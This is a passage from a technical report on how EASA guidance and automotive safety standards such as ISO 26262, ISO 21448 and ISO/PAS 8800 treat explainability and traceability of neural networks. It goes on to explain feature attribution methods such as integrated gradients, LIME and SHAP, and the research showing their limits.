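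EASA then concedes that learning assurance may not be enough either, because the W-shaped process may not give sufficient transparency into the inner design of a model, particularly a complex one such as a neural network. Its response is a framework of nine explainability objectives for reaching an "adequate" level of transparency, but it does not define "adequate". None of the objectives requires applicants to measure an explanation's faithfulness or coverage. An applicant could submit drawings of a network's filters without showing that they match how the network uses the filters or estimating how much of the computation they leave out.

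Under an EASA objective called SRM-01, the applicant decides whether learning assurance and explainability leave too much risk. If they do, the applicant adds a separate layer of protection under SRM-02. EASA's reason is that people may not always be able to open the "AI black box". A monitor written in traceable code would be one such layer. It could limit the damage from an unintended function that nobody had discovered, provided the engineers had anticipated the kind of output the function would produce.

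### Where the objectives apply

EASA varies its objectives with the assurance level. On the most likely reading of its table, applicants should meet EXP-01 to EXP-08 at DAL A, B and C, and may choose whether to meet them at DAL D. EXP-09 applies at every level.

Because EASA will not initially accept learned components at DAL A or B, DAL C is the only aircraft level at which applicants must choose explanation methods for engineers and authorities. Models that learn from unlabelled examples are limited to DAL D for now, so the requirement does not apply to them. Air traffic management software has its own four-level scale, and EASA accepts learned components only at the lower two levels, where the eight objectives again appear to be optional.

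EASA also says that developers should not, for now, reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component. This seems to rule out the approach of Dmitriev and colleagues, whose two DAL D networks would have avoided EXP-01 to EXP-08 as well as low-level requirements.

Engineers also use a trace to locate the effect of a change, and EASA's rules for reusing a trained model bear on that use. If an applicant moves the same model to a new computer, EASA expects no change under EXP-03. The applicant has to revisit EXP-03 for a new installation, a new application or a new development environment. An explanation is therefore specific to a trained model and its conditions of use. But EASA only tells the applicant to go through the objective again, so engineers who retrain the sign classifier for hail would have to produce new explanations without having to compare them with the old ones to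 see what the retraining changed.

### What end users receive

Ten further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern pilots, controllers and other end users. EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, where the system only improves the information people already use, such as a display of nearby traffic. From Level 1B, where the system helps people to decide, the applicant identifies which outputs need explaining and presents the explanations clearly. The applicant also decides how detailed the explanations should be and when they should appear, and lets users ask for more detail. For instance, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the change affects the aircraft's performance. Under the last two objectives, users learn what to do when the monitors detect a problem, and they receive warnings of unsafe conditions.

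Some of what EASA asks for comes close to the inner workings of the model. EASA says an explanation might include how the system usually reasons, either as a causal account or as the steps it took and the weight it gave to each factor. EXP-17, which requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid, is the closest of the nineteen objectives to requiring faithfulness. But it applies to explanations for end users, and EASA neither defines validity nor provides a means of compliance. No equivalent objective covers the explanations of the whole model that engineers review.

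Explanations for pilots also differ from traces in how much detail they should include. EASA notes that a long explanation loses its usefulness when time is short, and that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details. The wording of LLR-118 doesn't depend on how much the reviewer trusts the system. A good explanation for a pilot leaves out most of what the system did, but a reviewer looking for unintended function needs to know what was left out.

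At Level 3B, the highest level of automation, nobody supervises the system in operation. EASA no longer asks for explanations for end users at this level, only for engineers, authorities and investigators.

### From concept paper to rules

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the next step, makes Issue 02 the basis for new regulation. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act and could later extend to all of aviation. A second proposal is to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal, but EASA did not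 include that proposal in a list of recent work it presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026.

In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade magazine article on the proposal, EASA said the specifications address difficulties such as unintended behaviour, transparency, and inputs from outside the intended domain. It described explainability as a way for operators to understand a system's limits and to intervene. It used the language of traceability separately, for the data behind a model and the records that organisations keep for oversight and investigation. EASA also said that it does not allow models to keep learning in operation, so developers must make every update through a controlled and documented change. Any interpretability evidence would need a rule like this, since an explanation of one set of weights may be wrong once the weights change.

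The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took a stricter position in the same article. It considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions, and it wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as everything else on an aircraft. If regulators applied this literally, they could not approve trained networks at DAL C unless they accepted a list of weights as low-level requirements, and accepting such a list would not address the pilots' objection.

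EASA has meanwhile extended the concept paper. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described a wider scope and did not mention any change to the explainability objectives. The new issue adds three subjects, each with consequences for tracing:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There is no fixed set of labelled images to trace to a requirement, as Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, and developers would have to justify the practice environment and the rewards instead.
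- Symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and stored knowledge. When people write the rules, engineers can trace them much as they trace code. In Issue 02, EASA had already remarked that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards such methods.
- Level 3 systems, which operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This wording does not mention how an application produces its results, which was the subject of the 2024 definition. It is a one-line summary for a conference and may not signal a change of policy, but it fits the balance of the nine objectives. In the same paper, EASA accepts that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's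 behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as they do in conventional development.

### The FAA's measurements

An applicant could make all the measurements the FAA wants without looking inside the model or explaining anything. In this respect, the FAA's requests resemble EXP-04 to EXP-07 more than EXP-03.

The FAA and EASA also seem to mean different things by unintended behaviour. The FAA limits the term to behaviour on inputs outside the ODD, which a monitor of the kind in EXP-05 could help to catch. In the Halldale article, EASA listed unintended behaviour separately from behaviour on data outside the intended domain, so its usage seems to include the painted marking as well.

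So far the difference has had little practical effect, because the FAA agreed to a means of compliance for the cruising-altitude function at DAL D, where EASA's objectives on explanation methods appear to be optional.

### Whether any of this asks for a trace

EASA requires some tracing of learned components. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to the operational domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the whole system works. For a runway detector, a range of contrast in the camera image might trace to the system's minimum visibility.

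Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying methods or tools. They call traceability from the operational domain through the operational design domain (ODD) to the neural networks a key remaining challenge. Their method produces a chain of documents, from a description of how people will use the system, through tables of operating conditions, to the ODD of the learned component. They applied it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice, and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. The last step guides the choice of the network's inputs, but the chain does not cover what the network does with them.

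EASA's closest requirement to a search for unintended function is objective RU-03, which covers reused commercial models. The applicant has to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This is easy when the unused function is a visible output. If a bought detector reports vehicles as well as runways, engineers can ignore the vehicle reports. A function that shares its weights with runway detection is harder, because engineers would first have to discover it and then remove it without damaging the rest of the model. EASA does not explain how to do either, and it sets no similar objective for models that applicants train themselves.

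None of the explainability objectives requires code-level traceability, so an applicant doesn't have to link requirements to particular weights or state what any part of a network is for. Under EXP-02, EASA wants help in showing the absence of unintended behaviours, but it leaves the choice of method open. An applicant could therefore submit a description of the network's internal mechanism under that objective, with evidence of the description's faithfulness and coverage. But another applicant could submit saliency maps for a few dozen images under EXP-03, which sets no threshold that a reviewer could use to reject them.

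## What automotive safety standards ask for

EASA sets its own objectives and approves each aircraft design. In the car industry, the detailed expectations come mostly from voluntary standards, which carmakers commonly write into their supplier contracts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of these standards. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so a company that claims conformity has to meet every "shall".

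### Ordinary software under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Engineers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's scale. Part 6 deals with software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through its requirements one by one, using the 2011 edition that ISO replaced in 2018. Several "shall" requirements match the jobs of a trace:

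- The specification of a software unit describes its behaviour and internal design in enough detail for someone to implement it.
- Verification demonstrates, through traceability, that the units fulfil the safety requirements allocated to them.
- The unit design achieves "readability and comprehensibility", simplicity, and suitability for modification.
- Unit tests give confidence that there is no unintended functionality. Engineers also measure structural coverage, and if it is too low they add tests or justify the gap.

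SodiusWillert's *6 Steps To Maintain ISO 26262 Traceability Across Automotive Suppliers*, a software vendor's guide, describes two-way traceability between safety goals, requirements, design and verification results as the standard's core principle. The third item in the list is the clearest requirement in any of these texts that people be able to understand a design. Reviewers check it by reading during inspections and walk-throughs.

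### Why machine learning did not fit

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that the standard conflicts with machine learning mainly because it assumes engineers specify each component completely and can check each refinement against the level above. A training set cannot serve as that specification because it contains only a finite sample of inputs, while a specification covers every input. They also doubted that anyone could fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, since people seem to learn such categories partly from examples.

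They then assessed the 34 techniques that part 6 lists for software units. About 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. Some of these don't matter for a network, such as the rule against reusing variable names. They recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique, which for the naming rule is to make code easier to understand, so that developers could achieve it in another way.

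Salay and Czarnecki later estimated how much a missing specification and an unreadable model would each reduce the share of part 6's methods that remain usable. They counted highly recommended methods double.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |
| Engineers can interpret the model but have no specification | 50% | 52% |

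A pedestrian detector has both problems. On these figures, even a complete explanation of the network would leave about half of the methods unusable, because there would still be no specification to check against. The figures count methods without measuring how much safety each one adds, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply.

Interpretability would still help without a specification. Everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer who could follow the detector's reasoning would notice bad logic even with no requirement to compare it with. On this basis, Salay and Czarnecki proposed a new requirement that developers analyse test results to check that the network passed for the right reason, because passing for the wrong reason is a form of unintended functionality. The runway detector that relies on a painted marking would fail this check even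 with a perfect test score. For safety assurance, Salay and Czarnecki accept only explanations of the model's actual reasoning, not learned descriptions of how a person might justify the output.

In the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues also object to the whole idea of recovering a design from a trained network. Even if engineers could extract units with distinct functions, a slightly different training set could change that structure arbitrarily. The objection concerns networks that steer a car directly from sensor data, an approach they advised ISO not to encourage.

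### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

A detector that misses someone in a wheelchair has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because the software runs as designed. ISO states that part 6 of ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. It defines a functional insufficiency as a limitation in a system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition as a circumstance that turns that limitation into hazardous behaviour.

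In these terms, the painted marking is a triggering condition for a weakness in what the network learned. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) identifies clause 7 of ISO 21448 as the source for listing triggering conditions, and says clause 13 bears on sorting them into known and unknown after an incident. Safety engineers therefore have to understand when the system fails, which they can learn from scenario analysis, tests and driving data, but they don't have to understand why the network fails. A description of what a detector relies on could still suggest triggering conditions nobody had thought to test. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

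### Explainability in ISO/PAS 8800

The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) found no explainability standard for autonomous driving. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which developers apply to AI components alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as shifting emphasis from the implementation to data and tooling.

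Priyadershi and colleagues say that Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property. The annex probably gives only advice, because Jama Software (2025), a vendor of requirements tools, lists clauses 7 to 15 as the normative ones, and the table of contents of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) marks the first annexes as informative. No clause heading mentions explainability. In its summary, ISO says that safety-related properties "can be used" to build an argument for safety.

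A developer can turn that advice into an obligation by making it a safety requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving AI safety requirements, including functional requirements, the definition of the input space, safety analyses, weaknesses found in operation, and safety properties. A company could therefore write a requirement that its engineers be able to explain every missed pedestrian. It would then have to show that they can, but a company without such a requirement would not.

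*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, sets out many of the mandatory ("shall") requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Each refined AI safety requirement has to trace to a safety requirement from the surrounding system, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Dataset requirements have to trace to AI safety requirements. Verification has to provide evidence for confidence that unintended functionality is absent, much as in ISO 26262, but the guide lists no equivalent of structural coverage for finding such functionality.

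Developers also have to analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. These elements might be only the image pre-processing and the classifier, or they might include parts of the network. If they do, a developer today can argue that analysing those parts isn't practicable. A working interpretability method would weaken this argument without any change to the requirement's wording.

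#### Whether the safety analysis needs a causal explanation

Clause 13 requires developers to identify AI errors and the faults and insufficiencies that cause them. The standard describes these as a chain. In the wheelchair example, a seated person (the triggering condition) exposes the network's reliance on standing posture (the insufficiency), so the network misses the person (the AI error) and the car fails to brake. Identifying the insufficiency means making a claim about what the network learned.

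Priyadershi and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods cannot provide such a chain. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and a guidance document from the University of York, then asked whether the output of each type of method has the right form. SHAP, for example, ranks input features by their contribution to an output, but its list has no arrows from cause to effect. Of six types of method, only structural causal models, which have these arrows, met every criterion at least in part.

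The conclusion depends on Priyadershi and colleagues' strict reading of "causal", which requires a quantity that predicts what would happen if you intervened. They accept that another reading would favour the methods more evenly. All four work for NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a subclause on safety analysis based on test results, which suggests that engineers can do much of the safety analysis by testing.

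The paper's own trial shows that a causal model can have the right form and still be inaccurate. The trial applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and brightness, to 1,996 driving clips and fitted a causal model to the results. At the main statistical threshold, the model connected only three of the seven to changes in the car's path, although direct comparison showed that all seven had an effect. Attempts to identify the disturbance from later signals were right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time. Even a correct model of this kind would link a seated pedestrian to a missed braking manoeuvre without describing the computation in between.

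### A pedestrian detector from requirement to test

Hawkins uses a stop-sign detector as his example, and the same steps work for a pedestrian detector. The table uses his 95% and 0.90 thresholds and his conditions, but the distance is invented.

| Step | Content | Link that ISO/PAS 8800 requires | Where an explanation could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement for the component | Detect pedestrians near the planned path in 95% of frames in which one is within 40 m. | Comes from the vehicle's safety analysis | Nowhere, because no network exists yet |
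| AI safety requirement | Reach a mean average precision of 0.90 at every stated level of rain, fog, glare, lighting and obscuration. | To the safety requirement, or to a cause of insufficiency | A weakness found inside an earlier model could lead to a new requirement |
| Dataset requirement | Include images of every viable combination of these conditions. | To the AI safety requirement | It could show that the network relies on something the conditions leave out |
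| Model | Choose one trained network from several candidates and log the reasons. | A justification that the technology can meet the requirements | Engineers could compare what the candidates rely on |
| Tests | Use images that an independent team collected, with pass/fail criteria. | To the AI safety requirement | Engineers could check why the network passed |

Mean average precision combines how many pedestrians the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its bounding boxes fit. It replaces several vehicle-level requirements with one number, so Hawkins says developers must justify the claim that a detector meeting the threshold satisfies them all.

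A reviewer can check the reasoning behind the 40 m figure. A car at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 30 m to stop. Detection at 40 m leaves a 10 m margin, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds, or seven frames at ten frames a second. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all seven would be below one in a billion. But misses are not independent. A detector could miss every wheelchair user and still score 98% if wheelchair users appear in 2% of the frames.

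Setting the 95% is also hard. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that nobody has done this for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself and the driver takes over on request.

The data trace is stricter than the one for the runway sign classifier, whose requirements listed conditions one at a time. It is also hard to satisfy, because Hawkins's six features have 1,728 possible combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 classes of sign, and his example dataset has about 52,000 images. Developers have to rule out many combinations as not viable or fill the gaps with synthetic images, as Hawkins does for heavy rain.

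Examples that cover every combination of weather and lighting will still leave out wheelchair users unless someone adds them. A partial specification might help developers find such gaps. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, counts as a pedestrian, while anything over eight feet tall does not. A person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian who doesn't meet the first condition, so developers can use that condition to identify cases they still need to cover with examples. But they cannot easily check a network against it, because "leg" is as hard to specify in pixels as "pedestrian". If researchers could find a part of the network that reliably responds to legs, they could use it as a starting point for that check.

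Hawkins completes all these steps without an explanation method. He uses independent verification images, including difficult ones such as obscured signs in fog and low light, and tests how much haze the chosen network tolerates. This is good evidence about haze, but it gives no more assurance against an unsuspected, unintended function than performance tests do in aviation.

### Standards for AI and autonomy in general

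ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI in safety functions across industries. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing functional safety standards suffice, technology for which developers can make up the shortfall with additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. It treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one factor in the risk. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements because it is a technical specification. Their separate specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, gives guidance on who needs explanations at each stage of a system's life and what form those explanations might take, according to a summary of ISO/IEC (2025).

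ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that the standard identifies problems specific to neural networks, such as vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The company chooses the claims and the evidence. An assessor can reject a weak argument, but the company need not explain the network if its tests support its claims well.

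### The 2026 rules on automated driving

Regulators have now adopted the safety case too. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers similar ground. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft required an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather than a single performance threshold.

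According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after deployment, and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The summary lists no requirement to explain learned components. A draft guidance document gives examples of how to meet the safety-case requirements but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no obligations.

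### How the texts compare in force

| Text | Force | Who has to understand what | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, part 6 | "Shall", in a voluntary standard | Reviewers, the design of each software unit | Traces, inspections, tests and coverage |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Safety engineers, the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | Scenario analysis and tests |
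| ISO/PAS 8800 | "Shall" for tracing and unintended functionality; apparently advice for explainability | Assessors, the argument that the AI system is safe | Dataset traces, test results and safety analysis |
| UL 4600 | Requirements, in a voluntary standard | Assessors, the safety case | Whatever justifies the claims |
| UN rules of 2026 | Law in countries that apply them | Authorities, the safety case and safety management | Validation results and monitoring |
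| EASA's concept paper | Guidance that EASA can enforce through special conditions | Engineers and authorities, the model or its outputs | Documented explanation methods, with no threshold |

No automotive text in the table clearly requires a learned component to be explainable as a condition of approval. EASA's concept paper for aviation comes closest, because an aircraft applicant at DAL C must choose explanation methods, though a weak one might be enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about data, and under it each dataset requirement must be linked to a safety requirement. The strongest wording on understanding is still the readability requirement in ISO 26262, which was written for code.

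## Explaining single outputs after the fact, and how such explanations mislead

An applicant who has to document an explanation method under EASA's EXP-03 will probably choose a feature attribution method, which scores how much each input mattered to one output. Here "feature" means an input such as a pixel, not a pattern inside the network. These methods run on a finished network and place no limits on its design. For a runway detector, the scores form a saliency map. For the helicopter weight estimator, there would be 350 scores, one for each of the 25 readings of each of 14 flight parameters.

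### How the main methods score an input

Let f(x) be the network's output for inputs x₁ to xₙ. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradients of a linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are w₁ and w₂, which describe the function completely. A neural network is nonlinear, so its gradient at an input describes only how it behaves near that input. A basic saliency map shades each pixel by the size of the output's gradient with respect to that pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map of regions.

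Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which compare the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and developers can check that the scores' total is close to f(x) − f(x′).

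Other methods alter the input and watch the output. LIME, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) summarises it, approximates the network near one input with a simpler model that people can read. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the network on each, and looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (f(z) − b − w·z)² + a penalty on large weights

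The weights w are the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are inputs. A program switches them one at a time from baseline to actual values, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change it caused:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. SHAP, the best-known implementation, usually takes the values of the other inputs from a reference dataset. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, so programs sample some of the orders or treat blocks of pixels as single inputs.

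| Method | Question it answers | What an applicant might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a tiny change in this input change the output? | Supporting a claim that the output is stable near one example |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline does this input account for? | Accounting for one output relative to a stated reference |
| LIME | Which simple rule best imitates the network near this example? | Giving a reviewer an approximate rule and its measured error |
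| Shapley values | How much does this input add, averaged over all orders? | Dividing one output among inputs that act together |

### One function and three answers

Suppose x is the contrast of the runway markings and f(x) is the detector's confidence, with

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Confidence rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The camera delivers an image with x = 2, and an engineer wants to know whether contrast mattered.

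| Setting | Calculation | Score for contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The function is flat at x = 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | f(2) − f(0) = 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | f(2) − f(1) = 1 − 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to criticise the gradient, which gives no credit to an input that took the output from 0 to 1. They recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, which here favours 0. But if the ODD excludes contrast below 1, an engineer has good reason to use 1 as the baseline, because it is the lowest contrast the detector should meet. LIME's result depends on how widely the altered copies are spread. Without the penalty, copies at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 give a slope of 0, while copies at 0, 2 and 4 give 0.25.

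All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. If a certification document reported "contrast: 0" without stating the setting, a reviewer could believe that the detector ignores contrast, when it would fail without any contrast.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change in f to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the change equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

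### Scores without logic

Correct and incorrect code can get the same Shapley values, as in the gear warning example. At 40 ft with the gear not down, both conditions are true and the warning is on. The Shapley values divide the credit for this output between the two conditions, relative to a baseline where both are false. The correct code uses `and`, so whichever condition switches second turns the warning on, and each gets one half. If the programmer had typed `or`, whichever condition switched first would turn the warning on, and each would again get one half. A reviewer reading the code would see the wrong operator.

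Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. They also require implementation invariance, meaning that an attribution method must give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states this as a rule that attributions must ignore every aspect of the function's implementation, and notes that SHAP satisfies it too. The rule makes sense for explaining behaviour, since two sets of weights that always give the same answers should get the same explanation. But a trace has to connect a requirement to a particular part of the implementation, which these methods are designed to ignore.

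### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with over 95% accuracy on the training images but could only guess on new ones.

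Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised, and so did its combination with GradCAM. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

Randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores and reduced their rank correlation with the original scores to about zero. (Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Yet the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Runways have strong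 edges, so a map that highlights a runway may reflect the photograph more than the detector.

Later work complicates the conclusions about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to changed weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed on tasks built with several objects in each image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors, the type of network that would find a runway or a pedestrian.

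The tests can only reject a method, because a map that passes depends on the weights but could still describe them wrongly. The problem also extends beyond images. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and found its SHAP explanations hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

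### When methods disagree

An engineer unsure of one explanation method might run several. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a network that classifies photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and a version of SHAP reached 0.90 on the same kind of task, but they scored patches of the image instead of pixels. On a small network that used seven inputs to predict whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposing rankings for several defendants.

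Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Agreement between explanation methods isn't strong evidence that they are correct. LIME and SHAP both hide patches of the input and measure how the output changes, so they could easily make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduced a way to train a network so that explanation methods agree. An authority that accepted agreement as confirmation would have to ask whether the applicant had trained for it.

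### Why some scores can do no better than guessing

When explanation methods disagree, one of them could still be right. However, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't reliably show how a network's output responds when a given input changes near a particular example.

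The proof concerns methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate parts, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its part stood alone. With a single input and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at x = 2 to equal f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. The detector's confidence function gets a score of 1 and is flat at x = 2. The function f(x) = x/2 also gets 1 but is rising there. So does a function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and is falling as it passes through 1 at x = 2. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether more contrast would raise the detector's confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs.

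Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test. Its sensitivity is the chance of noticing that the output responds to an input when it does, and its specificity is the chance of clearing the input when the output doesn't respond. For any rule based on a complete and linear score,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no such rule guarantees more. The theorem applies to classes of models rich enough to include functions like the three above, and neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

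The guarantee covers the worst network in the class, so an applicant could object that training doesn't produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten trained networks for each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They varied an input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted how the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all five methods did about as well as guessing.

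The image result is limited because the experiment scored single pixels. A certification engineer would ask about a region, such as a painted marking, and a method that does poorly on pixels could still be useful on regions. The experiments give some support to the simple local methods for a network like the weight estimator, whose inputs are more like a table, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance when those methods would work.

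Another difficulty is that the estimator's readings half a second apart are nearly identical, so networks from two training runs could rely on different readings and still produce almost the same estimates. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint that reports a machine-checked proof, claims that no ranking of inputs this closely related can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Checking a proof by machine confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions fit a particular estimator.

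### Faithfulness benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence is several years old, and the methods have improved since, but researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness for judging the improvement. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that nobody can draw the correct map for a real photograph, because the network may rely on a shortcut that no person would expect. The paper instead uses a synthetic dataset of six shapes on cluttered backgrounds, in which only the shape predicts the label. This provides reliable correct maps for the synthetic images, but there are none for a runway detector trained on real approaches.

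The usual alternative is to hide parts of the image in the order the map suggests. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them one by one, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. If the map is good, the output should collapse early in the first run and late in the second. The score is the difference between the areas under the two output curves. On ImageNet, four methods for vision transformers scored between 0.27 and 0.38. The differences are statistically solid, and the paper's own method scored highest. But the scale has no threshold above which a map is good enough to rely on.

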